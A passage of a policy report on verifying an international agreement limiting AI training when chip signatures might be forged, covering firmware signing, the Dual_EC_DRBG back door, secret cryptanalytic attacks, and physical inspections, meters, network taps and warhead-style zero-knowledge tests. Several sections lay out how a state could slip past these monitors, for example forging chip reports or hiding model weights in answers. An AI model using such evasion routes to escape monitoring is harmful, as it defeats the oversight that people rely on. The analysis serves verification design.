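Whoever can update the signature algorithm can usually also change the program that counts a chip's operations. The chip's maker can do both with its signing key, and its government may be able to order it to do so. If the maker is in B's country, A may fear an update that exaggerates A's usage or shuts down A's chips. If the maker is in A's country, B may fear an update that hides a forbidden run.

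Under the kind of shared approval that Aarne and Petrie suggest for FlexHEG, A and B would both have to sign every update. With LMS, the second signature would add less than two kilobytes. The boot code in new chips could check both signatures, but in chips already installed it accepts the maker's signature alone. New firmware could require signatures from A and B as well, but the maker could later replace it with firmware that doesn't. Derived keys would at least reveal a change to the first piece of firmware, because the chip's public key would change too.

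Requiring both signatures also gives each state a veto. If A had broken P-384 and was benefiting from it, A could delay the replacement by repeatedly objecting to the new code. The agreement could prevent this by setting different rules for changing the algorithm and changing the program. Each chip would have ML-DSA and an unused backup, such as SLH-DSA, from the start. Either state could order a switch to the backup, but changing the counting program would require both signatures. Acting alone, a state could at most force an unnecessary switch.

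Before signing an update, experts from both states should read its source code and compile it on their own machines. If the maker has designed the build process so that the same code always produces the same file, both states will get the same hash. They can publish this hash and later check that the chips report it. Makers keep much of their firmware secret for commercial reasons, but they might agree to publish the small part that measures, counts and signs.

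Outside experts should also have time, perhaps 30 days, to examine the code. Trail of Bits found the bugs in Google's proof program only after Google had published it. A waiting period would be dangerous if an algorithm had just failed, which is another reason to install the backup in advance.

The two states also have to agree on when to retire an algorithm. Google could set a date for Chrome because it controls the browser, but neither A nor B has that power over the other. The agreement could therefore include rules that both can check:

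- Elliptic curve signatures end on a fixed date, no later than 2035.
- An algorithm is retired early if a published attack lowers its security level below an agreed figure, such as 112 bits.
- Elliptic curve signatures also end early if a quantum computer passes an agreed test, such as solving a 512-bit discrete logarithm.

These rules would not have retired P-256 in December 2026, because nobody had published an attack on it when Google acted. The agreement should also allow either state to retire an algorithm without giving a reason. That state could pay for the resulting inspections and replacement chips, to discourage unnecessary retirements.

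## Agreeing on algorithms with a rival that may hold a secret attack

A bank can usually follow its own government's advice on cryptography, but the parties to an AI agreement must share algorithms with a rival whose agencies design cryptography, advise on it and try to break it. Each state may fear that an algorithm the other proposes has a hidden weakness, or that the other has already broken the one they both use. If one state retires an algorithm without giving a reason, the other has to guess what its rival knows.

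Outsiders can't easily tell a hidden weakness from a hidden strength. In the 1970s IBM designed DES, the first American encryption standard for civilian use, but would not explain how it had chosen some of the cipher's tables. Many people suspected an NSA back door. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new way to attack ciphers, and DES resisted it unusually well. IBM later revealed that its designers had known the attack since 1974, had chosen the tables to block it, and had kept quiet after talks with the NSA. But the NSA had also persuaded IBM to accept a 56-bit key, short enough for a rich attacker to try every key.

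### A random number generator with a suspected back door

The NSA developed Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardized in 2006. It uses two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and keeps a secret number s. Each round has two steps:

1. The generator adds P to itself s times and takes the horizontal coordinate of the result as the new s.
2. It adds Q to itself s times, using the new s, and outputs the horizontal coordinate without its first 16 bits.

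Somebody who knows a number d for which P is d copies of Q can take one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and find the point that equals s copies of Q. Multiplying this point by d gives s copies of P, whose horizontal coordinate is the next secret number. A little more output shows which guess was right, and the person can then predict everything the generator produces. Anyone else would have to solve a discrete logarithm to find d.

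The standard didn't explain where P and Q came from. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out the possible back door in August 2007, but the generator remained the default in a widely used product from the company RSA Security. In 2013 leaked documents described NSA efforts to weaken commercial cryptography. NIST withdrew the generator in April 2014 (Hinchcliffe, 2026, *The New Crypto Wars*). Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency kept d, so the back door is strongly suspected but unproven.

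Someone else can also take over a back door. Juniper, which makes network equipment, used the generator in its firewalls with its own Q. In 2015 it found that an intruder had altered the code, and researchers showed that the intruder had replaced Juniper's Q with a different one.

Cryptographers distrusted Dual_EC_DRBG from the start, partly because its output was slightly uneven. A better design might have no such visible flaw. *The Twisted Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator* (Mui, Tang and Walsh, 2025) describes a generator that can hide a back door even though, under suitable assumptions, its output is indistinguishable from random.

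If A's chips made their keys with such a generator, whoever held d might be able to work out the keys, whatever signature algorithm the chips used. Even a hybrid signature would fail if both keys came from the same generator. The chips could instead combine the outputs of two independent generators, one from each state, so that the result stays unpredictable if either is sound.

The NSA also supplied the constants behind P-256 and P-384 without explaining them. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) traced them to an ordinary random number generator that started from the time of day. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) calculates that even if the NSA had chosen the time freely, it would have had only about 2^30 possibilities. The best known way to plant a weak curve would have needed about 2^70, a trillion times as many.

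This makes a deliberately planted weakness very unlikely, but it does not rule out an attack on every curve of that size. In the same article, Valsorda recommended the NIST curves over Curve25519. Seven weeks later, after the NSA's advisory, he inferred that P-256 and Curve25519 were probably both weak.

### The NSA's change of advice in 2015

From 2005 the NSA steered users of classified systems towards elliptic curves, with P-256 for Secret information and P-384 for Top Secret. *Assessing the Benefits and Risks of Quantum Computers* (2024) reports that by mid-2014 the agency planned to exclude RSA from October 2015. In August 2015 it instead announced a move to post-quantum cryptography and allowed RSA and Diffie–Hellman, an older key exchange, to stay in use with keys of at least 3,072 bits. It also dropped P-256 and advised suppliers who hadn't yet adopted elliptic curves not to spend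 much on doing so.

The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes examined possible explanations in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (2015). Perhaps the NSA had found an attack on elliptic curves, on RSA or on the post-quantum algorithms it was promoting. Other explanations involved no secret attack:

- The agency was thinking mainly of government users who had been slow to change.
- It expected RSA-3072 to resist quantum computers for longer than elliptic curves.
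- It wanted to mislead Russia and China.
- It needed to distance itself from elliptic curves after the Dual_EC_DRBG scandal.

The slow government users probably explain why RSA returned, since the NSA said some older systems would last longer than it had planned. That doesn't explain why P-256 disappeared, but the new list covered everything up to Top Secret, so the agency may have kept only the curve it had already approved for that level.

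Wang cites the same change of advice to support his theory that AI models have rediscovered an attack the NSA already knew. He points out that the 2015 list required about 192 bits of security from elliptic curves but only about 128 from RSA. He adds that Menezes suspects the same, and that a known weakness in elliptic curves would explain why the NSA long opposed hybrids that include them.

No document or official has confirmed this speculation. The argument about hybrids is particularly weak, because others had taken the same opposition as a sign that the NSA could break lattices.

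### American and Chinese standards

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Older public-key methods | P-384, RSA-3072 | SM2, on a 256-bit curve; SM9, based on pairings |
| Hash | SHA-384, SHA-512 | SM3, 256 bits |
| Symmetric cipher | AES with a 256-bit key | SM4, with a 128-bit key |
| Post-quantum key exchange | ML-KEM | Candidates under review |
| Post-quantum signatures | ML-DSA, LMS, XMSS | Candidates under review |

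The American column lists the NSA's choices for national security systems. SM2 and P-256 each provide about 128 bits of security against publicly known attacks, and a quantum computer would break both in the same way. If the rumoured attack on elliptic curves exists, SM2 provides about 85 bits. China's standard gives the curve's constants without explaining how they were chosen.

China is selecting post-quantum algorithms through its own competition, NGCC. The Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards launched the programme in February 2025, requested public-key and hash designs that October, and stopped accepting them at the end of April 2026, according to its *Introduction to Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC)* (2026). The institute invites public review and encourages designers to cooperate across borders.

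Ivezic's *NGCC Round 1* (2026) counts 104 public findings in the first three days of review in September 2026. An AI-assisted search found bugs in the candidates' code on the first day, and other researchers broke five designs on the second. According to CSO Online's *Beijing wants its own quantum-resistant encryption standards rather than adopt NIST’s* (2026), China planned in March to have national standards within three years. An agreement that started in 2027 would probably have no final Chinese post-quantum algorithm to use.

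The NGCC algorithms will not cover state secrets, so China's military chips might use algorithms that B's experts never see. China published a draft cryptography standard for civilian critical infrastructure in November 2026. Truby and Baysal warn that "PQC sovereignty", in which each power insists on its own post-quantum algorithms, could leave countries with incompatible systems.

The research itself is less divided. XJTLU, a university in Suzhou, says that its mathematician Jintai Ding was a core designer of the algorithm that became ML-KEM, and that his team broke several other candidates in NIST's competition. *Global Post-Quantum Migration Strategy White Paper* (Liu and Zeng, 2025) describes China's policy as a "dual-track strategy" of autonomy and leadership in standards, but also recommends that governments coordinate.

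### Three ways to use a secret attack

**Reading the other side's messages** is the hardest use to detect. If B had broken the key exchange, it could copy A's weights on their way to the trusted data centre. If A had broken it, A could learn which buildings B's inspectors planned to visit. Neither interception would leave a trace, but A might reveal what it knew by emptying a building just before each inspection.

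Governments have used cover stories to hide how they obtained intelligence. In 1917 Britain decoded a German telegram that proposed an alliance with Mexico against the United States. Britain wanted to show the telegram to the Americans without revealing how it had obtained it, so its agents got another copy in Mexico City.

**Forging its own compliance** would expose A to more risk. To hide a forbidden run, A would have to keep sending false reports for about 8,000 of its million chips. If B's inspectors measured the power use of 100 random chips a day, they would have a 55% chance each day of picking at least one of the 8,000, and a 99.6% chance within a week. B would first suspect stolen keys or false firmware. If it could rule out both, the most likely explanation would be that A had broken the signature algorithm.

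B would then warn its allies and replace the algorithm everywhere, including in its armed forces. A would lose an attack that it could have used for years against banks, companies and foreign ministries. This is a good reason for an agreement to use the same algorithms as the rest of the world. A would have less to lose by using an attack on an algorithm that only the treaty used.

B or a third state could fabricate a violation by A with only a few forged reports. Dated archives would expose a forged report dated to an earlier year, but not one dated today.

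A could defend itself against a forged signature if its chips used a suitable version of Lamport's signature scheme, in which the chip publishes hashes of its secret numbers. If the secret numbers have 512 bits and the hashes have 256, a huge number of inputs produce each hash. A forger who could invert the hash function would therefore almost certainly find an input other than the chip's secret number. A could then reveal the secret number, and the two inputs with the same hash would prove that somebody had broken the hash function.

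Michael Waidner and Birgit Pfitzmann proposed such "fail-stop" signatures around 1990. They don't help if a thief has copied the chip's secret numbers. If A is dishonest and can make collisions, it might also disown a genuine report, but doing so would reveal that the hash function had failed.

AI may push a state to use its secret attack sooner, because a state that expects others to find the attack soon has less to lose by using it now. If the NSA did know of a weakness in 2015, it kept the secret for about 11 years, but OpenAI reportedly reproduced most of Anthropic's elliptic curve attack within about a month.

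### What suspicion alone can do

Suspicion of a secret attack can weaken an agreement even if no attack exists. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A is hiding a forbidden run, which A could do only by forging its reports. If B thinks there is a 5% chance that A has a secret attack, a complete set of clean reports lowers B's estimate that A is hiding a run to about 0.6%. If B puts the chance of an attack at 50%, the same reports lower it only to about 5%. Both results are probably too low, because a state with an attack has more reason to cheat.

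Suspicion also makes it harder to change algorithms. When someone advises abandoning an algorithm, others could suspect, as people did in 2015, that the adviser can break it or its replacement. A might therefore reject an upgrade that would protect both sides just because B proposed it.

### Disclosing an attack or keeping it secret

Anthropic says it and OpenAI promptly told the US government about the weaknesses they found in 2026 and restricted access to the findings. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that US intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. A and B would have a similar reason for secrecy, since they might need years to update a million chips. If someone published an attack that needed little computing power in the meantime, any state could forge reports.

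Critics answer that secrecy leaves defenders unaware of attacks. Hinchcliffe argues that the history of Dual_EC_DRBG makes it very hard to accept new demands for secrecy. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, relays a Reuters report that the NSA wants a first look at any code-breaking discovery made with AI. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that large companies and independent experts also think controls on this research would harm national security.

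Some experts estimate that the best Chinese models are about 90 days behind the American ones, according to Wheatley. If so, keeping an attack secret might protect users for only a few months, but AI chips stay in service for years.

Telling one government first, as the companies did, matters even more when an agreement is between rivals. Suppose B is the United States, A is China, and the attack works on all 256-bit curves. B would have known of a weakness in A's national signature standard before A did. B might also have been able to forge reports from A's Intel processors, which sign with P-256. Nothing in the public record suggests that the United States has done this, but China could not rule it out.

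A and B could agree that whoever found an attack would immediately tell both states which algorithm it affected and roughly how much security remained, but would withhold the details until the chips had switched to another algorithm. The warning would help other codebreakers by showing them where to look. That risk seems acceptable, since leaks had pointed to elliptic curves within a week of the NSA's advisory anyway.

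CIRG also asks AI companies to report which systems resisted attack. This request is easier to meet, because reporting a failed attempt helps an attacker much less. But B would have to trust that A's companies had tried hard to break the systems and reported the results honestly.

### Choosing algorithms together

The most useful remedy is to require two signatures on every report, one made with each side's algorithm. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A can forge signatures made with A's algorithm and a 5% chance that A can forge those made with B's. If these are independent, the chance that A can forge both is 0.5%.

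Pairing P-384 with SM2 would be a poor choice, because a quantum computer would break both. Until China finishes its competition, A and B could combine ML-DSA with a hash-based signature that uses SM3. For commitments, they could pair SM3 with SHA-3, which has a different internal design. SHA-256 would be a weaker choice because SM3 closely resembles it.

Two signatures could also help with national rules. Truby and Baysal note that Chinese law requires government-approved algorithms for critical data, and the NSA has its own list.

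Any fixed constants should come from an open procedure, because a rival could hide a weakness in them. *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016) built a 1,024-bit prime that looked random but contained a hidden weakness, then used the weakness to calculate a discrete logarithm in about two months. The researchers knew of no practical way for an outsider to detect it. After the Dual_EC_DRBG scandal, the security expert Steve Lipner advised NIST to allow "no secret or undocumented components or constants", as *Evaluation of Computational Approaches of Short Weierstrass Elliptic Curves for Cryptography* (2022) records.

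A designer who takes an algorithm's constants from the digits of a familiar number such as pi still has some control over them, because the designer can try many familiar numbers and many ways of using them. A and B could instead each pick a random number, exchange hashes of the two numbers, then reveal the numbers and derive the constants from both. Neither could steer the result, except by refusing to reveal its number and forcing a new attempt, which the other would notice.

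Pedersen commitments need this protection because, like Dual_EC_DRBG, they use two fixed points. ML-KEM and ML-DSA need it less, since each key pair gets fresh random coefficients.

A and B could also pay for joint cryptanalysis, in which teams from both countries and neutral ones attack the proposed algorithms and publish the results. Neither state would contribute its best secret methods, but the teams might rediscover them. The teams would need AI models that are good at breaking cryptography. The NSA reportedly wants to restrict such models, and Anthropic and OpenAI are now training theirs to refuse this work, so the agreement would need an exemption for the teams.

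A duty to report breaks is harder to enforce, because B can't inspect what A's mathematicians know. The duty would work better for companies and universities, whose researchers often want credit for their discoveries. A state could prove that it had broken an elliptic curve without revealing its method. It would hash an agreed sentence to get a point on the curve, then publish that point's discrete logarithm, which anyone could check in a fraction of a second. To encourage reporting, the agreement could excuse a state that proves a break this way from paying for the replacement chips.

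## Verification that does not depend on unproven mathematics

If B could no longer trust any signature from A's chips, it could still count the chips, measure the electricity they use and question the people who run them. Scher and Thiergart sort verification mechanisms by three goals: finding AI chips, checking that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and checking that tests of a model are genuine. They conclude that most mechanisms need years of research, but that greater physical access, such as on-site inspection, can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

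### Measuring and reporting are separate steps

Many physical methods rely on digital signatures to authenticate the results they report. Suppose B installs a power meter in one of A's data centres, and the meter signs its readings with P-384 and sends them over the internet. If A breaks P-384, it can replace the readings in transit with false ones that carry valid signatures, even though the meter still measures correctly.

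B can avoid this by reading the meter in person. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, read device logs on site while the owner watches, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. B would get its data later, but A could change it only by tampering with the meter.

B can also use both methods. The meter could send a signed reading every minute and keep its own log behind a seal, and inspectors could compare the log with the readings each month. A mismatch would show that somebody had stolen the meter's key or could forge its signatures.

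### Physical and human methods

| Method | What it detects or prevents | What it misses | What it reveals about A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and inspecting chips | Missing or altered chips at declared sites | Hidden sites, and what the chips calculate | Where the data centres are and how large they are |
| Seals and cameras | Chips that A moves or opens between visits | Changes that A made before B sealed the chips | Staff movements and repairs |
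| Power and heat meters | Chips that work when A says they are off | Forbidden work that A passes off as a permitted job | How busy each site is, and when |
| Slow network links | Training spread across many groups of chips | Training methods that exchange little data | How A connects its chips |
| Re-running samples of declared jobs | False descriptions of those jobs | Jobs that A never declared | A pass or fail, if the building is secure |
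| Interviews and whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | Projects with a small, loyal team | Anything staff say beyond the agreed questions |
| Satellites and intelligence | Hidden sites and secret plans | Small or well-hidden sites | Anything A fails to conceal |

B could start counting chips immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as ready to use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. One type of tag, which American engineers developed for counting missiles, holds reflective flakes in clear plastic. Inspectors photograph the flakes' random pattern and check it against the photograph on their next visit. Nobody has proved that such a pattern is impossible to copy, but a forger would have to make each copy separately and attach it without being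 seen on B's cameras.

Power meters work well for chips that A says are switched off. They are much less precise for busy chips, because the share of a chip's capacity that a job uses can vary from under 1% to around 90%. Suppose A says its jobs used 30% of its chips' capacity when they really used 40%. The jobs then took only three quarters of the hours A declared, so a quarter of its million chips were free for other work, about 31 times the 8,000 it needs for a forbidden run. B could reduce the error by assuming that A runs its jobs as efficiently as anyone can. But when Meta trained Llama 3, the speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day, which is more than the 0.8% of A's chips that B can safely leave unaccounted for.

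Scher and Thiergart consider **limits on data rates** especially promising. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates, while chips that answer users' questions send out only text. Inspectors could divide A's chips into groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, a group needs about one megabyte a second for its answers. At that rate, sending one full update for a 100-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would take more than two days, and training needs many thousands of updates. One group alone would take about 62 years to reach the limit of 10^26 operations.

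Researchers are developing training methods that exchange less data, so B would have to tighten the limit over time. The slow links would also block permitted training runs, so A would have to move those runs to separate sites with closer monitoring.

When samples are re-run in the trusted data centre, B supplies and guards the machines so that A can't rig the test. A controls the walls and the exit, so it can block radio signals, search people as they leave, and let out only a pass-or-fail result. Each test then gives B at most one bit of information, however much computing power B has, while a terabyte of weights contains 8 trillion bits.

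**Interviews and whistleblower programmes** work better when more people would have to keep a secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting staff at Microsoft. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, B would have a 94% chance of hearing about it. For a team of 30, the chance falls to 26%, and AI systems that take over research work will make small teams more practical. To protect informants, A could agree to send all relevant staff to B's office for regular private visits of equal length. Staff could then report violations without A knowing who had done so and without needing encrypted phones.

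**Hidden sites** are the hardest to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The 8,000 chips in the example would draw about 8 megawatts, slightly too little for reliable detection. If A deliberately hides its chips, B can't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

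Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory onwards. This works better for new chips than for old ones. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others but would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Intelligence agencies might find some of those without A's consent, though other states would have trouble checking the agencies' claims.

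### The six-layer proposal

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines these methods with cryptographic ones in six layers. Each layer is a set of similar mechanisms meant to check compliance with the whole agreement without relying on the other layers.

| Layer | Cryptography it needs | What still works if signatures fail |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signatures on every report | Nothing that B can rely on |
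| Network taps, which copy data passing between chips | Signatures only to send data home, and A's keys if it encrypts the traffic | Taps that inspectors read on site |
| Sensors such as power meters, plus re-running | Hashes to fix the training records in advance | Sensors that inspectors read on site, and re-running |
| Whistleblower programmes | None | Everything |
| Interviews of staff | None | Everything |
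| National intelligence | None for most sources | Almost everything |

A failure of public-key cryptography would therefore remove one layer and slow two others. But the reliability of the three human layers is the hardest to estimate. According to the proposal, states should be able to introduce these layers with little preparation, whereas cheats could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

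The layers are also not fully independent. Network taps and sensors both need a trusted building where B can analyse the data, so a flaw there would weaken both. Whistleblower programmes and interviews depend on the same staff, so a state that can intimidate those staff will weaken both.

Each layer has to show that A describes its declared work accurately, that this work follows the rules, that known chips do no undeclared work, and that A has no hidden chips. If A cheats, it can choose whichever of these B checks least reliably. If B catches 99% of false descriptions but only 40% of hidden sites, A will build a hidden site and have a 60% chance of escaping detection.

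### How to check a warhead without seeing inside it

Nuclear inspectors similarly need to confirm that an object a state offers for dismantling is a real warhead, without learning how to build one. Earlier designs measured the warhead electronically and displayed only a yes or no, but each side could fear that the other had tampered with the electronics. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a test that never records secret design information.

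The test uses detectors full of tiny droplets, which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. With illustrative numbers, it works like this:

1. In private, the state that owns the warheads fires neutrons through a real one and counts the bubbles behind it. Suppose it finds 500 in one detector and 900 in another.
2. It takes fresh detectors and preloads them with the number of bubbles needed to bring each total to 1,200. The first detector gets 700 and the second 300. It covers the detectors so that the inspector can't see the bubbles.
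3. The inspector has two objects, a reference warhead that both sides accept as real and the object to be tested. The inspector picks at random which set of detectors to place behind each.
4. The owner fires neutrons through both objects, and both sides count the bubbles. If the objects are identical, every detector shows about 1,200.

A fake that let through 650 neutrons instead of 500 would produce about 1,350 bubbles in the first detector. Random variation is usually about 35 bubbles, so the inspector would notice. The owner could preload one set of detectors to match the fake, but the inspector has a 50% chance of placing that set behind the real warhead. Over five rounds, the owner has about a 3% chance of escaping detection.

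The inspector learns nothing from a successful test because the same neutrons would also have produced about 1,200 bubbles, with the same random variation, if no object had been there. The inspector could have generated the same numbers alone, so no amount of computing power can extract the design from them. The secrecy comes from adding two counts that the inspector never sees separately.

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tried this with seven detectors and two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium. An identical arrangement of cubes passed. The test clearly detected a mirror-image arrangement, an extra steel cube and a missing one. Replacing a steel cube with an aluminium one was harder to detect, since chance alone would produce a difference that large about 1.3% of the time. They did not test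 nuclear material.

Philippe and colleagues also calculated the odds for ten objects, including the reference. If the other nine are fakes and a wrongly matched object passes 10% of the time, the owner has a 19% chance of escaping detection in one round. Three independent rounds would reduce this to 0.7%.

A later experiment used neutrons at energies that particular isotopes absorb. The inspector sees only the combined effect of the object and a filter with secret contents. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* finds that one to two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium in the filter would hide any useful information about the object. By contrast, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* protects the measurements with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted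 data. This encryption usually relies on lattice problems being hard to solve, so a method for solving them could later expose the recorded measurements.

The physical test has weaknesses of its own. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, points out that a failed test can reveal part of the secret. If the neutron source didn't run, for example, the inspector would see the preloaded bubbles. Small errors in alignment could also leak information over many tests. The test shows only that the objects are identical, so without a reference that the inspector trusts, all of them could be empty containers. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) treats how to establish such a reference as an open question.

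### Physical substitutes in computing

The warhead test doesn't carry over directly to AI, because two identical chips can run different programs and neutron measurements wouldn't show the difference. Comparing the chips' power use with that of a reference run would be a closer equivalent, but A might be able to imitate the expected pattern.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes the nearest equivalent, a device that hashes all data entering or leaving state A's data centre and sends the hashes to state B. Normally both states would have to trust the device's processors. Here, each state supplies some of them, and passive splitters in the optical cables give both states a copy of the signal. This lets A confirm that B receives only hashes, and B confirm that A's processors haven't altered them. The splitters run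 no software that anyone could tamper with remotely.

B later picks hashes at random, and A takes the matching data to a secure building for checking. If A has misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 picks have a 96% chance of exposing it. The device is meant to stop A from getting the results of forbidden work out of the data centre, but it doesn't stop the work itself.

A could still hide data in a model's answers, because B has to tolerate small differences when it repeats the calculations. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that A could hide about 0.1 bits per token this way. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips at full capacity could leak a terabyte of weights in less than three days. Software that reproduces answers exactly would prevent most of this leakage, and some developers already have it.

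The design still needs hashes and commitments for generating random numbers jointly. It would therefore survive a break of elliptic curves or lattices, but not a complete failure of hash functions.

States A and B could replace even the hashes with a safe in the trusted data centre. A would copy each training record to a drive and lock it in the safe, which would have one lock for each state. Neither state could open the safe alone, so B couldn't read the record and A couldn't change it. As long as neither state can get past the locks and guards, both protections would hold even against unlimited computing power, which an ordinary cryptographic commitment can't guarantee. The safe would suit a few large training runs better than millions of small jobs.

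### Combining reports and inspections

Suppose that B has a 90% chance of catching a violation by A through cryptographic reports and a 50% chance through inspections. If the two methods fail independently, the chance that both miss the violation is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so B catches it 95% of the time.

If A can secretly forge the reports, they reveal no violations, and B's real chance of catching one is 50%. A is then ten times as likely to escape detection, while B still believes it would catch 95% of violations. If B notices the failure, it can inspect more often. The table assumes that each extra inspection has an independent 50% chance of success.

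| Situation | Chance that B catches the violation |
|---|---|
| Reports and inspections both work | 95% |
| Reports fail and B doesn't notice | 50% |
| B notices and doubles its inspections | 75% |
| B notices and inspects three times as often | 87.5% |
| B notices and inspects five times as often | 96.9% |

B therefore needs four to five times as many inspections to get back to 95%. If it can't find enough inspectors, it could ask A to switch some chips off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, requires this for chips that nobody can verify well enough, and requires inspectors or other approved methods to confirm that they stay off.

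The assumption of independence can fail in two ways. First, half of all violations may take place at hidden sites, where the inspections miss them. More visits to known sites won't help then, and B should spend the money on tracking chips or on intelligence. Second, B may use A's reports to decide where to inspect. Forged reports would then steer the inspectors away from the violation, and B's chance of catching it could fall well below 50%. Choosing some sites at random prevents this.

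B also shouldn't average over its doubts about the cryptography. Suppose B has a 95% chance of catching a violation if A can't forge reports, and a 50% chance if A can. If B thinks there is a 10% chance that A can forge reports, its average chance of catching a violation is 90.5%. But A is most likely to cheat if it can forge reports, so B should decide whether a 50% chance of being caught is enough to deter A.

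### Whether states would accept the inspectors

The main objection to physical verification is political. Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which the openness a state needs to prove its compliance may make it less safe. Cryptography eases this trade-off because a state can prove a claim while revealing little else. Inspectors, by contrast, see buildings and meet staff, and some may be spies. Koopmanschap and Barten also accept that concerns about sovereignty may limit verification before technology does.

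Rivals have accepted inspection before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American inspectors spent 13 years outside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched a plant in Utah. They monitored what left through the gates and didn't need to see most of the work inside. AI inspectors could do much of their job the same way, by reading meters, checking seals and watching the cables that leave a building.

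Cryptographic verification is also intrusive. A has to accept chips that report on it and firmware that could contain hidden flaws, whereas an escorted inspector can see only what is in the room.

The objection is strongest for military sites, where even power use could reveal when an operation is about to start. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. A could put its largest clusters in separate buildings that inspectors can visit without walking past anything secret, though it may still refuse to show what its armed forces run there.

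A and B could agree at the start how many extra inspections a suspected break in the cryptography would trigger, and keep enough trained inspectors to carry them out. If they discuss inspections only after the cryptography fails, B will be asking for access just when each side has most reason to suspect the other. The agreement could treat a refusal as a violation, as nuclear inspectors may do when a state won't cooperate. A few routine visits each year, while B can still trust the signatures, would show whether A is willing to admit inspectors.
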